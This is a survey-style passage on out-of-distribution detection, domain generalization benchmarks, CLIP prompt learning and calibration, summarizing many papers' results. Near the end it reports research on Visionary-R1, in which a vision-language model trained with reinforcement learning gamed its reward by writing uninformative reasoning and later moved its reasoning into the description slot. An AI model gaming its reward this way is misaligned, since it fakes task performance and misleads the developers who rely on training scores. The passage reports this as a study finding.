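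One of their tests trains a model on MNIST digits. The detector should accept digits from other sources, including photographs of house numbers, and reject letters from the notMNIST dataset. MSP's AUROC on the letters fell from 88.77% to 32.54% when the digits from other sources were included, which means that MSP usually ranked those digits as more unusual than the letters. SEM reached 96.74%. In the COVID-19 test, where the near-OOD images are bone X-rays and CT scans, MSP averaged 21.70% and SEM 97.24%. The gain was much smaller on ordinary photographs (75.73% for SEM against 71.55% for MSP). SEM also scored only 52.50% at separating chest X-rays from CIFAR-10 photographs, which ought to be easy.

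Yang and colleagues also tried detecting unknown classes by style alone, p(xₙ), on the classic MNIST test, which has no restyled digits. This averaged 99.78% on near-OOD and 99.96% on far-OOD images, better than every established method they tried. A near-perfect score on that test is therefore not evidence that a detector responds to an image's class.

Zhang and colleagues extended the full-spectrum test to ImageNet-1K by adding corrupted images, artistic renditions and newly collected photographs of the known classes. Near-OOD AUROC fell by more than ten points for most methods, and from 76.02% to 60.79% for MSP. MOS, which sorts the classes into broader groups, had the smallest drop, from 72.85% to 66.17%. Rejecting a restyled image can still be the right choice, because the classifier labelled only 54.35% of the enlarged set of known images correctly, against 76.18% of the ordinary ones.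 A detector that accepted every known image would therefore let many wrong labels through.

### Whether detectors respond to class or appearance

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tested whether newer detectors had become better at recognizing new classes or only at recognizing new datasets. (This is William Yang of Princeton, not Jingkang Yang.) They took unknown classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-1K comes, so that both sets of images had the same origin. They then removed classes that overlapped with known ones in meaning or appearance, such as violas, which people can hardly tell from violins in photographs. The final dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

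They compared nine detectors on 13 networks. On OpenImage-O, an older test set from a different source, ASH beat MSP by 5.5 points and a method called ViM beat it by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, ViM equalled MSP's 79.8%, ASH scored slightly lower, and no detector beat MSP by as much as one point. Most of the apparent progress over MSP disappeared when the difference in source was removed.

The researchers also tested whether the detectors could separate artistic renditions of known classes from ordinary photographs of unknown ones. All nine scored below 50%, with MSP at 48.0% and ViM at 35.9%. In another experiment they used untrained networks with random weights. The detectors should have performed at chance, but they tended to flag blurred images and accept noisy ones. These results suggest that some scores respond directly to low-level image features.

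MSP has a clearer advantage when the aim is to catch a classifier's wrong labels, whatever their cause. When William Yang and colleagues counted misclassified images of known classes as inputs to flag, MSP beat the other eight detectors on all five pairs of datasets. A developer who mainly wants to prevent errors may therefore have little reason to replace MSP.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that detectors responded more strongly to differences in class than in appearance. They split CLIP's features into content and appearance, then sorted ImageNet-21K images by how far each differed from ImageNet-1K in both respects. For most detectors, AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the smallest to the largest difference in content. MSP's AUROC rose by 5.59 points per step in content and changed by 1.95 points per step in appearance.

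The two findings are compatible. Long and colleagues varied the appearance of unknown classes but compared them with ordinary photographs of known ones, so they did not test whether detectors reject a sketch of a known class, such as a dog. They also note that ImageNet-21K contains few drastic changes of style. When they generated images in styles such as papercut, many detectors did treat a stronger style as a sign that an image was OOD. Detectors thus seem to respond mainly to class when images look roughly like the training photographs, and increasingly to appearance as the resemblance weakens.

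### What a classifier can learn about unknown classes

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these methods measure the wrong things, a problem that cleaner datasets would not fix. A classifier trained on cars and trucks learns the features that separate cars from trucks, but its training does not require it to learn what separates both from a dog. Methods such as KNN measure whether an image's features are atypical, and MSP measures whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose, but neither measures whether the image came from the training distribution.

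Bayes' rule shows what information is missing:

$$\frac{P(\mathrm{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\mathrm{ID}\mid x)}=\frac{p(x\mid \mathrm{OOD})}{p(x\mid \mathrm{ID})}\cdot\frac{P(\mathrm{OOD})}{P(\mathrm{ID})}$$

Known-class data provide information only about p(x | ID), the distribution of known inputs. Li and colleagues give an example in which known inputs follow a normal distribution around 0 and unknown inputs follow one around 2, both with a variance of 1. The values −2 and 2 are equally unlikely under the known distribution, so even a perfect model of the known data could not show which is more likely to be unknown. But if known and unknown inputs are equally common, the odds are about 7 to 1 that 2 is unknown and about 400 to 1 that −2 is known.

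To estimate how much the features limit detection, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from both known and unknown images, although a real detector would have no unknown images to train on. On ImageNet-OOD, the classifier's AUROC still fell more than five points short of 100%, even with features from a very large network, DINOv2 ViT-G/14. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is too strong because a nonlinear detector could in principle do better with the same features.

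They also kept only the most useful directions in a distance-based detector's feature space, which improved detection by more than ten points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. A developer who doesn't know which unknown classes will appear can't choose the best directions in advance.

Confidence-based scores also do poorly on photographs that show several known objects. They are in-distribution, but the classifier may divide its confidence among the objects. The scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Across 14 models, the scores also accepted more than 60% of unknown images, on average, at a threshold that accepted 95% of known ones.

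Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure improved detection on most of their tests but cut accuracy on restyled images of known classes by more than ten points. They also tried adding an "unknown" class trained on cups and skyscrapers, which worked for bottles and cans but not for hamsters and mice. They considered Bayesian methods and ensembles too, which can measure uncertainty about the model's parameters, but this uncertainty shrinks as data from known classes accumulate, whether or not unknown classes exist.

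The argument rules out a guarantee, but detection can still be useful because features learned for one set of classes often separate others too. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024), Long, Zhang and colleagues examined when this happens. They trained one network with 100 dog breeds merged into a single class, alongside 99 other classes, and another with the same breeds as separate classes. On unfamiliar breeds, MSP scored 51.4% with the first network and 74.0% with the second. This supports Li and colleagues' explanation, and it also shows that developers can use finer training labels to make a detector sensitive to differences that matter for its use.

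### A trained class in the "unknown" set

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, traced an extremely poor result, an AUROC of 32.6%, to a mistake in a test. The test used the Tobacco document collection, with memos as the near-OOD class, but memos were also in the model's training data and in the data that defined "normal" for the detector. The detector correctly treated them as familiar, and the test counted this as failure. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

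The error made detection harder, unlike the overlap in OpenOOD v1, which made it easier. It does not appear to affect OpenOOD's smaller image benchmarks. Balachandran checked for it in 24 pairings of models and image datasets of the kind OpenOOD uses. The check flagged one pairing, a CIFAR-100 model tested on CIFAR-10, and Balachandran attributes this to the difficulty of that pair, not to a leak. The audit did not cover ImageNet-scale benchmarks.

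William Yang and colleagues found known objects in the supposedly unknown test images of ImageNet-O and Species, two of the datasets that OpenOOD v1 drew on. ImageNet-O includes "pastry dough", for example, although "dough" is an ImageNet-1K class. OpenOOD v1.5 uses neither dataset. One of its near-OOD sets is NINCO, which Bitterwolf and colleagues checked by hand to exclude known objects.

### Prompt learning for detection

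CLIP allows detection with little or no training, because its probabilities for the listed classes can serve as an MSP score. Zhang and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP clearly beat an ImageNet classifier on far-OOD images, but results on near-OOD images were mixed. CoOp's loss, however, rewards only correct classification of the known classes.

In 2023, Miyai and colleagues introduced LoCoOp, which adds a detection objective to CoOp. Its OOD examples are features from parts of the training images that do not show the labelled class, such as the grass in a photograph of a dog on a lawn. Training discourages the prompt from matching these features to known classes. This method requires no extra images, but grass may be a poor substitute for an unfamiliar animal.

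NegPrompt (2024) learns negative prompts, which describe what does not belong to a class. The same templates work with any class name, so a developer can train them on some of the known classes and apply them to all. Miyai and colleagues report that NegPrompt outperformed CoOp and LoCoOp on a hard test that divides ImageNet's classes into known and unknown.

DeCoOp, also from 2024, reduces CoOp's classification errors on new classes by using a detection step that helps separate them from the base classes. Its evaluation mixes the two groups, as the all-labels test in the CoCoOp paper did.

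## Whether benchmark gains carry over to deployed models

A developer who sees a method raise a benchmark score may expect it to make a deployed system safer. That expectation rests on four premises:

1. Methods designed for distribution shift beat ordinary training when researchers tune both fairly.
2. The shift in the test is new to the model and resembles the shift it will meet in use.
3. Rejecting unknown inputs removes the dangerous errors.
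4. Confidence scores and thresholds chosen before deployment stay valid afterwards.

### Specialized methods against ordinary training

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools the images from all source domains and minimizes the average error. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) used a testbed called DomainBed to compare ERM with eight domain generalization methods on seven datasets. For a given dataset, every method used the same network (usually a ResNet-50) and the same image augmentation, and they trained it with 20 random draws of its settings for each held-out domain. They chose among the 20 resulting models in three ways and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets, in per cent.

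| Images used to choose the model | ERM | Best of the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| Set aside from the training domains | 67.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) |
| From a held-out training domain | 63.8 | 64.7 (MMD) |
| From the test domain | 68.9 | 69.4 (MMD) |

CORAL and MMD both align feature distributions across domains. Neither beat ERM by as much as one point, and picking the best of eight methods after seeing the results already makes them look better than they are.

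ERM also beat the best published averages on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them. On Office-Home, it scored 67.5%, against 65.5% for a 2020 method by Zhou and colleagues. These comparisons are less fair because much of the earlier work used smaller networks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that ERM led because of their larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and they acknowledged that older methods might improve with the same changes.

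In their survey, Zhou and colleagues accepted the lesson about tuning. They also doubted that aligned features stay constant in a new domain. If those features do change, that may explain why the specialized methods gained so little.

Specialized methods can outperform ERM when the domains differ in the way a method assumes. In Colored MNIST, a digit's colour helps to predict its label, but the relation between colour and label varies by domain. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features on which the same classifier works best in every domain. IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5% when the researchers chose models using images from the test domain, but IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0% when they used images from the training domains. Some IRM models relied less on colour, but a developer with no data from the target domain could not have identified them.

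*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) offers an explanation for this contrast. A misleading cue is easier to remove when it is simple and shifts strongly between domains, as colour does here. The shifts in DomainBed's photographs and drawings are subtler and involve many features. Even on a version of Colored MNIST, IRM's lead over ERM shrank from 3 points with 500 training images to 1 point with 2,000, and the 3-point lead was not much bigger than the variation between runs.

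Later re-evaluations have not revived the case for specialized methods. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation, and applies similar controls to nine methods that combine several types of input. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2025) notes that scores have risen sharply since researchers began building on models pre-trained on web data, and that it is unclear how much of the rise comes from better methods.

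### Pretraining on the test style

Pretraining also affects whether the test domain is really unseen. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of the problem does not cover pretrained weights, so a model may have learned about the test domain before the experiment begins.

The problem is greater for CLIP, because web data contain many sketches and paintings. Mayilvahanan and co-authors first examined it in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They removed training images that closely resembled those in test sets such as ImageNet-Sketch, and CLIP models trained on the rest still generalized well. But the remaining data still included other images in the same styles. By a later estimate, at least 6.4% of the remaining images, about 11 million, were renditions such as drawings,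 paintings and graphics.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore tried to remove the style altogether (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They labelled thousands of images by hand and trained a classifier to tell natural images from renditions. They made it strict enough that 98% of the validation images it accepted as natural were natural. They then used it to extract 57 million natural images from LAION, a public collection of image-text pairs from the web, and trained CLIP on them from scratch. For comparison, they trained other CLIP models on sets of the same size that included renditions. The table gives percentage accuracy on test sets they cleaned in a similar way.

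| Training images (57 million) | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| Random web images | 36.99 | 39.58 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images did not fall. The relative loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more photographs did not reduce it. The exact loss may not carry over to the original CLIP model in Zhou's main experiments, which divides images into smaller patches and was trained on different data. Still, CoOp's results on sketches and renditions are probably better evidence that a learned prompt preserves CLIP's existing ability to recognize drawings than that it can handle a new style.

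A user may not care about the difference. If a deployed system will receive the kinds of image that are common on the web, earlier exposure to them helps, and the benchmark score is a fair guide. The score is a poor guide for images that are rare on the web, such as those from a new medical scanner or a factory sensor. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so some learning does transfer between styles.

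### Whether the test contains the harmful shift

A test can be new to the model and still leave out the kind of change that causes failures. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns from pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand, and labels any animal on grass a cow. Grass is a spurious cue, meaning one that predicts the label in training but may not elsewhere. Only a test with camels on grass, or cows on sand, would expose the problem.

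Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular benchmarks lack tests that expose reliance on spurious cues. Their evidence is a pattern called accuracy on the line, in which models that score higher on the training distribution usually also score higher on the shifted test. If the test reversed a spurious cue, the models that relied on it most would score higher on the training distribution but lower on the test, so the pattern should break down. The researchers derived the conditions under which a shift exposes this reliance, then audited leading datasets and found that most show accuracy on the line. They suggest building tests from natural upheavals, such as a pandemic.

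The same pattern could also mean that spurious cues rarely do much harm in practice, but Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that averages can hide the harm. Suppose a new model raises accuracy from 80% to 85% on 900 test images but lowers it from 60% to 40% on another 100. Overall accuracy still rises, from 78% to 80.5%. They built a method to search for groups of test images on which the usual pattern fails, and found such groups in widely used benchmarks. Such a search will find some groups by chance, but the images in these groups also shared recognizable content, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

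This criticism also limits what can be concluded from DomainBed. ERM nearly tied with the specialized methods there, which is good evidence that those methods are not worth the extra effort under the shifts in its datasets, but weak evidence that ordinary training is safe when a cue's relation to the label reverses.

### What a perfect detector would miss

No detector recognizes every unknown input, but researchers can simulate a perfect one because they know which images in a benchmark are unknown. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues did this in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) for classifiers of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They paired each dataset with three sets of unknown classes, three changes in appearance (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three adversarial attacks, which alter an image to make a classifier fail. They tested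 two types of network on each pairing, for a total of 54 scenarios. The simulated detector rejected every out-of-distribution image and accepted all the others, and the researchers counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught.

Across the 18 scenarios with unknown classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the errors. It missed a larger share when the shift was a change in appearance or an attack.

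The errors got through because classifiers also mislabel familiar images. A ResNet in the study labelled 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and a perfect OOD detector would accept the other 6.3% too. If the detector counted moderately brightened images as OOD, it would reject all of them, including the 80.4% that the same network still labelled correctly.

The 7% also depends on how many unknown images a test contains, and they may be much rarer in deployment. If 100 of 10,000 images are unknown and the classifier mislabels 6% of the other 9,900, a perfect detector of unknown images would prevent 100 errors and leave 594, or 86% of all errors.

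Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should score a detector by whether it catches the classifier's errors, whatever their cause. When they compared six real detectors across the 54 scenarios, the rankings for catching errors differed from those for catching OOD images. William Yang and colleagues' finding that MSP is the best of nine detectors at catching wrong labels is consistent with this difference.

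OOD detection can still be useful. A developer can estimate the error rate on familiar images before deployment and decide whether it is tolerable, but cannot do the same for classes nobody has thought of. Failing to recognize one obstacle on a road may also do more harm than confusing similar cars hundreds of times. The experiment counted errors without weighing their consequences, so it shows that detection is not enough for safety but does not measure how much danger detection removes.

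### Confidence after prompt learning

Many detectors, and many rules for when to ask a human, depend on the classifier's confidence. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Researchers usually measure departures from this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort N predictions into K groups by confidence and compare the average confidence in each group b with the share of correct labels:

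$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{|b_k|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b_k)-\mathrm{conf}(b_k)\bigr|$$

If a model gives every label with 90% confidence and only 60% are correct, its ECE is 30%. AUROC does not measure this mismatch, because it depends only on how a score ranks the images.

Zhou co-authored a study of this problem in prompt learning, *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which tested seven adaptation methods on the eleven datasets of the base-to-new protocol. CoOp's average expected calibration error was 2.95% on base classes and 13.84% on new ones, where it was usually too confident. In one of the highest-confidence groups of predictions on the new texture classes, confidence exceeded accuracy by 41.6 percentage points, so a user who trusted those labels because of their high confidence would often have been wrong.

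The standard remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the model's scores by one constant to make its probabilities more or less extreme. Wang and colleagues found no single constant that suited both base and new classes. Fitting it on base classes barely reduced the error on new classes, to 12.95%. Fitting it on new classes reduced that error to 7.56% but raised the error on base classes to 13.05%.

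They traced the overconfidence to the text vectors. Prompt learning moves the vectors of some new classes away from those of the base classes, and the model is most overconfident about those that end up furthest away. Their correction lowers confidence according to how far a class has moved. It needs only the class names, and it cut CoOp's error on new classes to 7.00%.

Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, got closer to CLIP's original calibration by adding two penalties to the training. One controls the size and spread of the gap between the correct class's score and its nearest rival's, and the other keeps the mean and covariance of the text vectors close to CLIP's. In their tests, the calibration error on new classes was 4.43% for zero-shot CLIP, 12.45% for CoOp and 4.79% for CoOp with both penalties. KgCoOp, which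 already keeps its text vectors close to those of the hand-written prompt, had an error of 3.71% without the penalties. CoOp is the extreme case, but other methods also did worse than zero-shot CLIP. MaPLe, which adapts the image network as well as the text prompt, had an error of 5.76% on new classes, and KgCoOp had an error of 6.02% on base classes, against 3.58% for zero-shot CLIP. Neither study tested images from classes outside the user's list.

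### False alarms when unknown inputs are rare

A threshold can also disappoint in use when the detector works exactly as it did in testing. Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 inputs are unknown. A detector catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 30% of the other 9,900, which is 2,970 images. It raises 3,065 alarms, and only about 3% of them are real. In general, if π is the share of unknown inputs, TPR the share of them that the detector catches and FPR the share of known inputs that it wrongly flags, then

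$$P(\mathrm{unknown}\mid\mathrm{alarm})=\frac{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\pi+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}$$

If half the inputs were unknown, 76% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Its AUROC would be the same in both cases, so a developer cannot work out the number of false alarms from a leaderboard.

Whether it is acceptable for only 3% of alarms to be real depends on how much work or disruption each alarm causes. A laboratory might be willing to have staff re-examine 31% of its images to catch 95 of 100 unknown ones, and some of the false alarms would still be useful because the classifier had mislabelled those images. A driver who had to take the wheel at every alarm would probably stop responding if 97 of every 100 were false. Raising the threshold reduces the number of alarms but lets more unknown inputs through. For half of the alarms to be real while the detector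 still catches 95 of 100 unknown inputs, it could wrongly flag only about 1% of known inputs.

### Tests on medical and road images

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) extended OpenOOD's code to medical images and tested 24 detectors that work on an already trained classifier. Its three benchmarks cover brain scans, microscope images of tumour cells and video frames from gallbladder surgery. The near-OOD images include brains with strokes or tumours, cells from other cancers and instruments from other operations.

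OpenOOD's rankings did not hold on medical images. ASH beat MSP and KNN on ImageNet-1K's near-OOD images, but on the medical images it averaged an AUROC of 57.57%, well behind KNN at 71.58%. MSP averaged 53.19%, little better than guessing. Detectors that use the network's internal features generally did better than those that use only its output probabilities, the reverse of the pattern on ImageNet-1K. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and fall into fewer classes, which may keep the features of known images closer together, but they do not settle the cause.

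The surgical benchmark shows that a classifier can be more confident on unfamiliar images than on known ones. When it labelled known images "grasper", its average probability was 79.07%. When it gave the same label to images of unfamiliar robotic instruments, the average was 94.04%. Detectors based on output probabilities had an average AUROC of 33.71% on those images, so they usually ranked the unfamiliar instruments as more normal than the known ones.

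MDSEns, which measures how unusual an image's features are at several layers of the network, had the best average, 96.14%. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this figure may be misleading. MDSEns separated cells almost perfectly when the species, scanner and institution had changed as well as the cell type, but did much worse when only the cell type had changed. It seems to respond largely to equipment and appearance, as the style-only score in the full-spectrum paper did. It also set its layer weights using example OOD images, which a hospital might not have.

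Gutbrod and colleagues disagree with the full-spectrum approach on one point. They want detectors to distinguish ordinary images from restyled images of known classes, because a medical classifier may be unreliable on scans from new equipment. A detector that accepts such scans would score well in the full-spectrum test and badly in theirs.

*Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) describes an experiment with buses and trucks in which the researchers raised the strength of the link between colour and vehicle type from 0.75 to 0.9. Measured accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2%, but truck detection on an unbiased test set fell by 21%. This supports Salaudeen and colleagues' warning that a rising score can come from a spurious cue. The experiment did not compare OOD detectors, so it does not show whether OpenOOD's rankings would hold on the road.

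### Shortcuts in models that generate answers

Zhou's later work takes up a related problem in models that give text answers to questions about images. In *Visionary-R1*, Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025), with Zhou as corresponding author, used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, on 272,600 questions with answers but no worked reasoning. The model writes eight responses to each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward depends on whether the answer is correct and whether the response follows the required format, with reasoning before the answer.

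The reward did not require useful reasoning. Xia and colleagues report that the model learned to write short, uninformative reasoning that was enough to answer easy training questions but failed on harder ones. GRPO raised the original model's score on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, only from 61.5% to 61.8%, and lowered its score on the broader MMBench from 82.1% to 78.6%.

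To address this, they make the model describe the image before it reasons. The model earns an extra reward if its own language component can answer the question from the description alone. They also gradually relax a penalty for moving away from the original model. The resulting model scored 69.4% on MathVista and 84.1% on MMBench. With a small, fixed penalty, however, the model also exploited the new format by putting its reasoning in the space for the description and leaving the reasoning section empty.

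This only partly extends the evidence to generative models. It is another case of a model learning to get training reward in a way that does not carry over to new questions. But Xia and colleagues inferred the shortcut from the model's responses and scores and did not test it by changing one cue at a time, so the description may have helped only by making the model read the image more accurately. They tested one small model and did not examine calibration or whether the model rejects unfamiliar inputs.

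*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) more directly tests how spurious cues affect vision-language models. The best model scored 37.9% on the paper's benchmark of errors caused by such cues. The models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the score does not measure current models.
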